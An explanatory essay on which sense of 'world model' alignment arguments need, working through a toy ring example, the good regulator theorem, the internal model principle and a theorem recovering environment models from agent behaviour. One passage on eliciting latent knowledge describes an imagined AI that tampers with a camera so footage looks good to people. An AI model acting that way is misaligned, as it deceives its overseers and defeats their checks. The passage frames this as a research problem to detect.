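# Which notion of world model alignment arguments actually require

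## Three claims that go by the name "world model"

In the loosest sense, a world model is something inside a system that represents the system's surroundings, such as a map, a simulator or a running estimate of where things are. The idea is older than AI. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, engineers often supply such a model or train one as a separate module, so they know where it is. It is harder to tell whether a network has formed a model that nobody gave it, and where that model would be. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, however, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can do without an internal copy.

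AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Many alignment arguments start from the premise that a capable enough system has a model of the world, and then consider what its designers could do with that model. But people mean different things by "world model". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" because it covers learned simulators and video generators, and some would extend it to any rule for choosing actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes using the model to interpret the present situation from using it to simulate how the world will change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

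For the alignment arguments, three claims need to be kept apart.

- The *correlation claim*: an observer can recover information about the environment from the system's internal states or its behaviour.
- The *structured-model claim*: the system has internal states that mirror the environment's states or dynamics, and editing them changes its behaviour as if the world had changed.
- The *planning claim*: the system chooses actions by using such a model to predict and compare their outcomes.

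### Some vocabulary

A *policy* is the rule that maps an agent's observations, and any goal it is given, to its next action. It describes only behaviour, so two agents with quite different internal workings can have the same policy.

The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state of the environment, given the current state and the action taken. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write this function as $P_{ss'}(a)$ and define a world model as any approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ whose error stays within some bound $\epsilon$. Li and colleagues require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. The structured-model claim covers both definitions because it refers to "states or dynamics".

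*Regret* is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible on the same task. Richens and colleagues use a version with a failure rate $\delta$, in which the agent must reach each goal with at least $(1-\delta)$ times an optimal agent's probability of reaching it. If an optimal agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

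The other two terms come from research on the internals of neural networks. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a system's internal state to see how its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues illustrate both with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, which is what a very simple probe would find. Radford's group then intervened by fixing the neuron's value, and the network wrote negative text when the value was zero and positive text when it was one.

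### Six cells in a ring

A toy case shows how much the three claims can differ. Six cells, numbered 1 to 6, form a ring with a passage between each pair of neighbours. An agent sees its starting cell and its goal cell, then moves without seeing anything more. Each move takes it one cell up (to the next number, with 1 following 6) or one cell down. It takes the shorter way round, and if the start and goal are opposite each other, so that both ways take three moves, it goes up. There are 30 start-goal pairs. The transition function is deterministic and has twelve entries, one for each combination of cell and move. For example, moving up from 3 always leads to 4.

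Agent A stores a string of moves for each of the 30 start-goal pairs. For start 2 and goal 4, the string is *up, up*; for start 2 and goal 6, it is *down, down*. A copies the string for the pair it saw and makes the moves in order. The pair stays in A's memory, but A never uses it again.

Agent B keeps the goal and a counter for its own position. Before each move it works out

$$d = (\text{goal} - \text{counter}) \bmod 6.$$

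If $d$ is 0, B stops. If $d$ is 1, 2 or 3, B moves up and adds one to the counter. If $d$ is 4 or 5, B moves down and subtracts one. The counter wraps around as the ring does.

Agent C also keeps its goal and position, along with a transition table that lists where each move leads from each cell. On each turn, it searches the table for the shortest route to the goal, takes the first step and updates its position. C therefore has a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) adopts the working hypothesis that agents contain these three parts.

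The three agents make the same moves in the same order on all 30 pairs, so they share one policy, which has zero regret. This could happen on a ring of any size. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a table can mimic any function on any finite set of test cases, so testing alone never rules one out. Knowing the size of the program helps, because a table grows with the number of cases it covers and a program that computes the answer does not. A's table holds 54 moves. For a ring of 600 cells it would need 54 million, while B would only need its 6 changed to 600 and its 3 changed to 300.

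For twelve of the pairs, the agent makes a single move, such as *up* from 3 to 4 or *down* from 4 to 3. Because the agent always arrives, those twelve moves give an observer the ring's complete transition function. This requires only the policy, so it works equally well on A, B and C. The observer can also recover the agent's position, even inside A. If the goal in memory is 4 and one *up* remains to be played, A must be in cell 3, and a probe could learn to do that subtraction. The correlation claim is therefore true of all three agents.

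An intervention separates A from the other two. Suppose each agent starts at 2 with goal 4, and we interrupt it after one move, in cell 3. If we change B's counter from 3 to 5, then $d = (4 - 5) \bmod 6 = 5$, so B turns back. It moves down to cell 2, its counter goes to 4, and it stops. That is the wrong cell, but moving down is what an agent really in cell 5 ought to do. C does the same if we change its stored position from 3 to 5. A has no such variable. It no longer reads the pair in its memory, so it still goes up whatever we write over the pair. We could replace the remaining *up* with *down*, but then we would have worked out the new behaviour ourselves; nothing in A derives it from a changed position. Li and colleagues describe the general problem: one part of a network's internal state may contain a good model of the world while the output depends only on another part.

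Shutting a passage separates B from C. Before the agent sets out from 2 for 4, we mark the passage between 3 and 4 as shut in C's table by changing two entries, up from 3 and down from 4. C's search then finds only the long route, and C goes through 1, 6 and 5, although it has never made a four-move trip before. The same edit changes the route for exactly nine of the 30 pairs, those whose shorter route used that passage.

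Nothing in A or B can be edited to produce that effect. The detour takes four moves, but the longest string in A's table has three, and B stops after at most three moves whatever its counter and goal are set to. B's rule for updating its counter follows the dynamics of the ring one step at a time, but B never runs that rule ahead to predict where a route would lead, and it has no entry for a passage. To match C, someone would have to rewrite nine strings in A or design a new rule for B.

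Suppose a builder actually bricks up the passage. If the agents are not updated, all three walk into the wall on the same nine pairs, and their average regret rises from 0 to 0.3. C's transition table does not prevent this while it is out of date, but two corrections to the table bring C's regret back to 0.

Something like this happened with a real network. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that researchers from Harvard and MIT had trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without having learned a coherent map of the streets. When they blocked 1 per cent of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. The collapse is evidence about the model's internal structure, because a difference in structure is most likely to show in how the model behaves off familiar routes.

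### Which claim implies which

The planning claim implies the structured-model claim. A planner in this sense chooses its action based on what the model predicts, so changing the model changes the choice, at least when it changes which predicted outcome is best. For example, closing the passage between 5 and 6 in C's table doesn't affect the trip from 2 to 4. The structured-model claim implies the correlation claim, because an observer can read the environment off an internal state that mirrors it.

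Neither implication holds in reverse, as A and B show. A probe that reads the agent's position with perfect accuracy does not rule out A. A successful edit of the position rules out A, but not B or C.

Even a model of the dynamics much richer than B's would not amount to planning. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the two by role: a world model is descriptive and approximates how states evolve under actions, while a planner is normative and picks actions to serve an objective. Many different planners can use the same model, and a model can also exist without a planner, as in a video generator that only forecasts. Without its search, C could still use its table to answer questions about the ring, but it would not choose moves.

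The same example shows the limits of behavioural evidence. Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent's policy determines an approximate transition function, and they add that this establishes a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". On the ring, anything extracted from the policy alone is equally true of A, B and C. Li and colleagues accordingly refuse to infer a world model from performance. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board by looking up move sequences in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

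### Four arguments and a deflationary reading

Four arguments in alignment lean on the premise that a capable system has a model.

A *selection theorem* shows that whatever performs well enough on given tasks must have a particular internal property. John Wentworth, who proposed the research programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021), hopes that such results will reveal what inner structure training tends to produce. He separates the question of whether an agent has a world model from the question of whether it searches within that model or directly in the world.

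Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes aligning a system by editing it. The method is to find the system's internal concept for whatever it ought to pursue, find its *retargetable search* (an internal problem-solving process that takes a goal as input and would work for many goals), and set the goal input to that concept.

The third claim is about *latent knowledge*, information that a model uses in its predictions or actions but does not report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond by searching for actions predicted to produce camera footage that looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the camera. If the AI's predictor gets the doctored footage right, it seems in some sense to know about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to report that tampering.

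People also hope to read a system's goals from its internals. Behaviour alone isn't normally enough to infer them, because the inference also requires a model of the environment. After someone tampered with its counter, B walked back to cell 2 and stopped there. An onlooker might conclude that B wanted to be in cell 2, although the goal in its memory was cell 4 all along.

The *deflationary reading* contrasts with all of these. It holds that "the system has a model" means only that an observer can usefully describe the system that way. Agent A goes from 2 to 4 just as if it were keeping track of its position, and anyone who treats it that way will predict its every move on all 30 pairs. On the deflationary reading, that is all it means for A to have a model, and B and C have one in the same sense. The reading therefore depends heavily on what "usefully" means. Richens and colleagues note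 that classical representation theorems, which turn an agent's choices into beliefs and preferences, may let an observer assign a specific world model and set of preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random. The description would fit, but it would predict the agent's next move no better than chance.

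## The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle

If good performance required a model, we could know that a capable system had one without looking inside it. Researchers often cite two theorems as proof that good performance does require a model. The good regulator theorem comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals. The internal model principle comes from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) shows that psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have all relied on these theorems. In 2013, Martin Seligman and three co-authors cited the good regulator theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models, by which they meant representations that can simulate possible futures. Their claim is close to the planning claim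 and is stronger than the theorem supports.

### Conant and Ashby's proof

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, work with three variables. $S$ is the state of the system being regulated, $R$ is what the regulator does, and $Z$ is the outcome, given by a fixed function $Z = \psi(R, S)$. In one of their illustrations, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. $S$ covers the movements of the bird and the gun, $R$ is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and $Z$ is where the shot ends up. The states occur with fixed probabilities $p(S)$, and a regulator is a choice of $p(R \mid S)$, the probability of each action in each state.

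Their measure of success is the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z),$$

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and largest if all outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator makes $H(Z)$ as small as possible. Conant and Ashby prefer entropy to a numerical error because it also works for outcomes that one can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl. The price is that entropy measures consistency and ignores whether the outcome is any good. Alfred Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), borrows an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. Its entropy is close to zero.

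Suppose $S$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the regulator chooses $R$ from 0, 1 and 2, and $Z = (S + R) \bmod 3$. If the regulator always chooses 0, the outcome is as random as the state, with an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. To do better, the regulator has to cancel the state. If it chooses 0 in state 0, 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the outcome is always 0 and has an entropy of 0 bits.

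The core of the proof is the lemma that, in an optimal regulator, all the actions used in a given state yield the same outcome. Suppose our regulator cancels states 0 and 1 correctly, but in state 2 it tosses a fair coin between action 1, which yields outcome 0, and action 2, which yields outcome 1. Outcome 0 then has probability 5/6 and outcome 1 probability 1/6, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. Biasing the coin towards action 1 makes outcome 0 more likely, and the entropy keeps falling until the regulator always plays action 1.

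The general argument is the same. If a regulator in some state uses two actions with different outcomes, we can shift a little probability towards the action whose outcome is already more likely overall (or towards either action if the outcomes are equally likely). This makes the two outcome probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy, so the original regulator wasn't optimal.

The lemma still allows a regulator to choose at random between actions that have the same effect. Say we add a fourth action, 3, that does exactly what 0 does. In state 0 the regulator could toss a coin between 0 and 3, and the outcome would be 0 either way. Conant and Ashby reject the coin toss as unnecessary complexity, pointing out that always using one of the two actions leaves $H(Z)$ unchanged. Once every such coin toss is removed, the regulator has exactly one action for each state, so its action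 is a function of the state, $R = h(S)$.

This function is the "model" of the title. Conant and Ashby describe the regulator's actions as "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping $h$". They concluded from the theorem that there can "no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment".

### A shut valve as a model of water pressure

In the cancelling example, $h$ gives a different action for each state, so anyone who watches the regulator can work out the state. The proof doesn't require $h$ to have this property. Suppose the states and actions are the same but $Z = S \times R$, where $S$ is the pressure in a water pipe, $R$ is how far a valve is open, and $Z$ is the flow. If the valve stays shut, the flow is 0 whatever the pressure. The entropy of $Z$ is then zero, there is no randomness to remove, and $h(0) = h(1) = h(2) = 0$ is a valid function from states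 to actions. By the theorem's definition, the shut valve is a model of the water pressure. Yet its position carries no information about the pressure, and the regulator would do just as well without measuring it.

Thobani makes the same point with a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. Holding the putter at 63 degrees is then optimal, but doing so doesn't model the position of the hole. Harwood concludes that the theorem is a neat result about random variables and entropy, but that we learn little about models from it.

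There is trouble at the other extreme too. If the outcome were the difference between state and action, the best regulator could copy its input straight to its output. John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that this identity function would count as a model as well. The cause is an assumption in the proof that the regulator receives $S$ itself. It never has to work out the state from partial evidence, which is the job most people want a model for. (Wentworth's repaired theorem drops this assumption and is really a result about memory.)

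The simplicity step also proves less than the title states. Thobani notes that it shows only that some optimal regulator is a function of the state, not that every one is. A regulator without noise may well be harder to build than one with noise. Conant and Ashby admit that optimal regulators which are not models can exist, but dismiss them as needlessly complex. This is a serious gap in a claim about what training will produce, unless training penalises this kind of complexity.

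### The thermostat objection

Harwood's explanation uses a thermostat that measures changes in the outside temperature and acts on them. Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that an ordinary room thermostat instead measures the temperature of the room, which is $Z$, and has no access to $S$. The theorem's diagram has no arrow from the outcome to the regulator, so he argued that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats, or to any control system that senses the variable it controls.

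Harwood suggested cutting the loop into time steps, so that each temperature reading becomes the state for the next action. Kennaway wasn't persuaded, and pointed out that even precision temperature controllers sense only the temperature and apply a simple formula to the error, with no sign of a model of the room. Another commenter replied that the theorem concerns optimal behaviour, so it hardly matters if a simple loop is good enough for every practical example.

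That reply is mathematically correct, but it removes most of what made the theorem attractive. The lemma applies only when $H(Z)$ is exactly minimal, so it doesn't cover the coin-tossing regulator above, which gets the outcome right five times out of six. Any result about trained systems will have to allow for a failure rate, as Richens and colleagues' theorem does.

Conant and Ashby called regulation by error, which is how a thermostat works, "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method", because something has to go wrong before the regulator can act. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates more heat when the blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. Normally, nerves in the skin detect cold air and the cow responds before its blood temperature drops. Conant and Ashby therefore concentrated on regulators that get their information directly from the cause of the disturbance.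 Control engineers mostly worked on regulation by error, and they found that a regulator that receives only its own error can eventually remove that error entirely, but only if it has the right internal dynamics.

### Why a constant disturbance needs an integrator

Let $x$ be the difference between a room's temperature and the temperature we want. It changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u + d,$$

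where $u$ is the heat that the controller adds or removes and $d$ is a disturbance, such as an oven that someone has left on. Take $d = 1$. Without any control, $x$ settles at 1.

A controller can push back in proportion to the error. With a gain of 9, $u = -9x$, and the equation becomes $dx/dt = -10x + 1$. The temperature stops changing at $x = 0.1$, so a tenth of the error remains. A gain of $k$ leaves $1/(1+k)$, so a gain of 99 would reduce the error to 0.01, but no finite gain removes it. Holding $x$ at 0 requires $u = -1$, and a proportional controller's output is 0 when the error is 0. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes it as the classical lesson of the 1930s that error feedback by itself reduces the final error only with high gain.

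We could also fix $u$ at $-1$. That works until the disturbance changes to 2 or the heater loses some power.

An integral controller adds up the error over time and pushes back in proportion to the total:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = x, \qquad u = -z.$$

The system can come to rest only if $z$ stops changing, which requires $x = 0$. It settles at $x = 0$ and $z = 1$, because the roots of $s^2 + s + 1 = 0$ have negative real parts and so any departure from that point dies away. If the disturbance rises to 3, $z$ climbs to 3 and the error disappears again.

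Once the error is zero, the integrator satisfies $dz/dt = 0$. A constant disturbance $d$ satisfies the same equation, $dd/dt = 0$, and $z$ has settled at the same value as $d$. This is what control theorists mean when they say that the controller contains a model of the disturbance.

The converse also holds, which is what makes this a principle. Suppose a controller keeps the error at zero permanently. Then $dx/dt$ is also zero, so the first equation requires $u = -d$ at every moment. But the controller's only input is $x$, which is zero, so it must generate $-d$ internally. To do this for a constant $d$ of any size, it needs an internal state that holds whatever value it has when the input is zero, and an integrator provides one.

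Now let the disturbance be $\sin t$, like a slow daily swing in the weather. An integrator with no input holds still, so it cannot produce a wave. A sine wave obeys $d'' = -d$, and the controller needs a part that obeys the same equation:

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = z_2, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = -z_1 + x, \qquad u = -z_2.$$

With $x = 0$ this is an oscillator that keeps swinging at any amplitude. In the full system the error drives the oscillator until $z_2$ matches $\sin t$, and then the error vanishes. The table gives the size of the long-run error for each controller (for the waves, the amplitude).

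| Controller | $d = 1$ | $d = \sin t$ | $d = \sin 2t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Proportional, gain 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Integral | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Oscillator | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The integral controller does worse than no controller against either wave, because its correction always comes late. The oscillator does not help against a constant disturbance, and it does worse than no controller against a wave with twice the frequency it was built for. The proportional controller has no internal state and is never perfect, but it does quite well in every column. Each internal model therefore lets its controller cancel only one type of disturbance exactly, and it can do harm against other types.

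Francis and Wonham (1976) set out the principle for linear systems in *The internal model principle of control theory*. As Paunonen and Pohjolainen state it in *Reduced order internal models in robust control*, a controller for such a system keeps working despite changes in the plant (the thing it controls) if and only if it contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics for each output it regulates. Requiring the controller to work despite changes in the plant rules out tricks like fixing $u$ at $-1$.

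### Integral control in a bacterium

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by alternating between straight runs and tumbles, which point it in a new direction. When the concentration of a nutrient rises, it tumbles less, so it runs longer in the same direction. If the concentration stays at the new level, the bacterium returns to its usual rate of tumbling within minutes, which leaves it ready to respond to the next change. Biologists call this return to the usual rate perfect adaptation.

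Yi, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explained this as integral control. Earlier theory and experiments had shown that the adaptation stays precise even when the amounts and reaction rates of the proteins involved change dramatically, just as an integrator removes the error whatever the exact strength of the heater. The role of $z$ is played by methyl groups that enzymes attach to the cell's receptors and remove, a process that *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* identifies as the integral controller. Adding up an error chemically is quite simple. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level and activity* describes the usual method, in which the output controls how fast the cell makes a molecule, while the cell removes that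 molecule at a rate that doesn't depend on its amount. The amount then keeps changing until the output returns to its reference level.

If this counts as a world model, its content is that the background concentration stays the same. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, note that the return to resting activity is guaranteed only when the input remains constant. A bacterium that swims towards food meets a rising concentration, and an integrator lags behind a steady rise. (In the heating example, $d = t$ leaves a permanent error of 1.) This error is useful to the bacterium because it keeps it from tumbling while the concentration rises.

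Adaptation alone does not prove that a system contains an integrator. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* mentions systems that adapt by other means, such as an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which a stimulus triggers a response and, by a separate route, something that suppresses it. The stronger evidence for integral feedback in *E. coli* is that the cell still adapts after large changes in its own parts.

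### What the general principle assumes

Wonham extends the principle from linear equations to any system with a set of states and a rule for updating them. The source of the disturbances, which control theorists call the exosystem, runs by itself and drives everything else; Wonham compares it to an orchestra playing to an attentive but passive audience. Let $\alpha_E$ be its update rule, let $\alpha_C$ be the controller's, and let $\gamma$ give the controller state that goes with each exosystem state once the system has settled. Under Wonham's assumptions,

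$$\alpha_C(\gamma(e)) = \gamma(\alpha_E(e)),$$

and $\gamma$ never assigns the same controller state to two different exosystem states. In other words, it makes no difference whether we update the outside world and then look up the controller state, or look up the controller state and then update that. The two run in step.

Harwood's explainer *The internal model principle* (2025) shows that the proof is very short. Its assumptions include that the controller runs by itself while regulation is perfect, and that different states of the world eventually lead to different controller states, which is called detectability. If two states of the world shared a controller state, the controller would behave identically from then on in both cases, which would contradict detectability. When a reader complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, Harwood replied, "That sounds about right",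 and added that the substance lies in the claim that real controllers satisfy the assumptions.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine those assumptions in detail. They list four.

1. There is an environment that nothing else influences, a plant that responds to the environment and the controller, and a controller that receives input only from the plant.
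2. Whatever state the whole system starts in, it eventually enters the set of target states and stays there.
3. While the system is in a target state, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. Once the system has settled, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

Baltieri and colleagues consider the third assumption strong. It fails, for example, when there is noise and the target allows some margin for error, because the controller has to react to the noise to stay within the margin. An ordinary on-off thermostat violates the assumption even without noise, because it can keep the room between two nearby temperatures only by switching in response to the thermometer. So neither this theorem nor Conant and Ashby's applies to Kennaway's thermostat.

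The fourth assumption is the one they find hard to motivate. Good regulation gives no reason to expect it to hold. It does hold for the integral controller, where $d = 1$ always occurs with $x = 0$ and $z = 1$. But suppose someone installs an idle clock in the controller's casing and we count it as part of the controller. The same disturbance now occurs with many states of the whole system, one for each clock reading, so the assumption fails even though the controller regulates the room exactly as well as before.

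Without the fourth assumption, Baltieri and colleagues can still prove from the other three that the controller models the entire settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. The fourth is necessary only to get a model of the environment alone. Their definition of a model is permissive. It requires a map from the states of the larger system onto the states of the controller that stays correct as both change over time, but the map may lump many states together, so even a controller with a single state would qualify. They also remark that such a map exists outside both systems, in the description that a designer or theorist gives of them. This fits the deflationary reading better than it fits the word "internal".

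Baltieri and colleagues then connect this kind of model to Bayesian filtering, in which a reasoner tracks a changing world by predicting how it will change and correcting the prediction with each new observation. The result is the posterior, the probabilities the reasoner should give to the possible states of the world after seeing the evidence. They prove that whenever a controller has a model in the control-theoretic sense, an observer can consistently interpret the controller as a filter. In this interpretation, each controller state stands for a set of world states that are still possible, without assigning them probabilities.

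It is a very limited filter, though, because the observations never change the posterior. While regulation is perfect, the error signal is zero and gives the controller no new information, so its "beliefs" track the world only because its own dynamics happen to move them correctly. The integral controller did use its input earlier, when the error drove $z$ from 0 to 1, but the theorem describes only the period after that. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorists' notion of a model is too restrictive and that filtering is more general.

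### How the two results compare

| | Good regulator theorem | Internal model principle |
|---|---|---|
| What is modelled | The present state of the system | How the disturbance changes over time |
| Main premises | Exactly minimal entropy; no needless randomness; the regulator receives the state | Perfect regulation; a controller that runs by itself once the error is zero; a condition that ties its states to the environment's |
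| Meaning of "model" | The action is a function of the state | The controller's states move in step with the environment's |
| What follows | The correlation claim, unless the function is constant | The correlation claim and half of the structured-model claim |

Harwood points out in *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* that good regulators respond to their environment without modelling its dynamics, whereas the internal model principle describes controllers that model those dynamics but don't respond to the environment's state. An agent with a world model in the usual sense would model the dynamics and respond to the state.

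The internal model principle establishes the mirroring half of the structured-model claim. The heating example also shows the other half, the effect of editing. If we change $z$ from 1 to 3, the controller immediately applies $u = -3$, as if the disturbance had tripled. The room gets too cold, and the resulting error brings $z$ back to 1. Similarly, adding methyl groups to a bacterium's receptors should make it tumble more, like a cell that had adapted to a richer place and then lost it.

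The general theorem does not guarantee this, because it doesn't require the controller's state to affect anything. Harwood imagines two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, that move in step and satisfy the theorem's conditions. Each is therefore a model of the other, but damaging or resetting one has no effect on the other. Thobani's main counterexample, unlike the clocks, involves a working part, the suspension spring of a bicycle. With a suitable choice of variables, the spring meets the principle's criteria for an internal model of the ground under the front wheel, since its length follows the height of the terrain.

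Thobani thinks a model should make predictions about its target that an agent can use to guide its behaviour, and finds this missing from both theorems. The oscillator comes closest, since its state follows the course of the disturbance without being given information about it. But like Agent B's counter on the ring, it tracks only the current state of the world. It has one response to each state and no alternatives to compare. Neither theorem supports the planning claim, and the simulated futures that Seligman and his co-authors wanted would need a different argument.

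## Recovering a model of the environment from behaviour

The internal model principle is about a controller that does one job perfectly, whereas Richens and colleagues consider an agent that accepts many different goals and sometimes fails at them. They prove that if the goals are varied enough, the agent's choices determine the transition function of its environment to within a bounded error. An observer only needs to know what the agent would do first for each goal, and doesn't have to look inside the agent or see how its attempts turn out.

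### Goals of depth n

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, on the next step or eventually. A sequential goal lists several of these in order, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal contains several lists, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each is to work, so the robot's choice is evidence about those probabilities.

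A goal-conditioned agent is a policy whose input includes the goal. In the theorem, the policy is deterministic and has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on every composite goal of depth up to $n$. As before, this means its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times an optimal agent's. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

### At most k, or more than k?

Say a robot throws a ball at a basket from a marked spot and scores with probability $P$. We want to learn $P$ from the robot's choices, so we give it a composite goal with two branches:

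- turn left first, and then score at most $k$ times in ten throws; or
- turn right first, and then score more than $k$ times in ten throws.

The robot can't change its chance of scoring (a deliberately bad throw would be a different action), so its only decision is which way to turn. If $P = 0.3$, the chance of at most two baskets is 38 per cent and the chance of more than two is 62 per cent. The chance of at most three is 65 per cent and the chance of more than three is 35 per cent. An optimal robot therefore turns right when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2 and left when $k$ is 3 or more. We raise $k$ until the robot switches, divide that value of $k$ by the number of throws, and get $3/10 = 0.3$. Each time, we can stop the robot after its first turn, before it throws.

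This goal has a depth of 21. The turn counts as one step and each throw counts as two, because the robot must throw from the right spot and then get the right result.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose a branch only if that branch is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. It could switch at $k = 2$, 3 or 4, so our estimate of $P$ would be between 0.2 and 0.4. It could not switch at $k = 1$, because the chance of at most one basket is only 15 per cent.

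For any transition probability $P$ and our estimate of it $\hat{P}$, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Take $P = 0.5$. If $n = 101$, which allows 50 throws, and the agent is optimal, the error is at most about 0.07. If $n = 10{,}001$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the error is at most about 0.02. The bound is tighter in the second case, despite the 90 per cent failure rate, because small errors in $P$ greatly increase the chance of failure on long goals of this kind. Suppose a robot behaves as if $P$ were 0.52. It would expect 2,600 baskets in 5,000 throws, so if it has to choose between making at most 2,590 and making more than 2,590, it chooses more. When $P$ is really 0.5, that branch succeeds about once in 200 attempts, while the other almost always succeeds. The robot's failure rate on this goal is over 99 per cent, which exceeds the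 90 per cent allowed. Any agent that stays within that limit has to act on nearly the right value of $P$.

The bound is zero when $P$ is 0 or 1, so an observer can recover deterministic transitions, like those of the ring, exactly. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If $P = 0.001$ and $n = 101$, it is about 0.0045 even for an optimal agent, so the theorem allows an error more than four times as large as $P$. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need not learn unlikely transitions. The recovered model could therefore omit a rare accident, even one that matters greatly to people.

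### Agents that look one step ahead

Some capable agents don't need a model even in this sense. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state, with no guarantee for longer-term goals. They prove that its policy puts no limit on the transition probabilities, which could still take any value from 0 to 1.

If someone always picks whichever of two coins is more likely to land heads, we can infer from their choice how the coins rank, but not how often either one lands heads. If the coins are identical, either choice is optimal whatever the probability. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal for next-step goals. Longer goals avoid this problem because they can compare different counts of the same transition. For example, the choice between betting that a player will make at most three baskets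 in a fixed number of shots and betting on more than three depends on a single probability, that of making a shot.

On the ring, we could recover the transition function from single moves, but only because we also knew that the agent always arrived. If we had known only that it made the best available move, we could not have inferred that the move worked.

### An experiment with 20 states and 5 actions

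Richens and colleagues tested a simpler procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The procedure offers the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If $P = 0.3$, for instance, the robot should prefer three misses in a row (probability 0.34) to one basket, but it should prefer one basket to four misses in a row (0.24). Those two choices imply that $P$ is between 0.28 and 0.32.

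They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. At every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so $\delta = 1$ and the theorem guarantees nothing. The procedure still recovered the transition function quite accurately, because the agents did well on average. The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities.

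| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error at first, but it then levels off, at a lower value for agents with more experience. This is probably because the agents already had an explicit model. Each one estimated the transition function from its own experience and calculated its choices from that estimate. The procedure used only the choices, but with enough of them it would converge on the agent's estimate, including its mistakes. So the experiment is good evidence that one can recover an explicit model from behaviour. Richens and colleagues did not try the procedure on an agent without an explicit model, which would have been a harder and more relevant test.

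### Random policies and hidden states

Many agents choose partly at random, and few can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For random policies, the failure rate has to be below one half. A robot that tosses a fair coin to decide which way to turn succeeds half the time, because the two branches together cover every possible score. This is at least half as good as optimal, but the robot's choices reveal nothing about the environment. If the failure rate is below one half, the robot must favour the better branch whenever the branches' chances of success differ enough, and the observer looks for the $k$ at which its more frequent turn changes. The resulting estimate is less precise than for a deterministic agent. With $P = 0.5$, 50 throws and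 a failure rate of 0.2, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.13, instead of 0.08.

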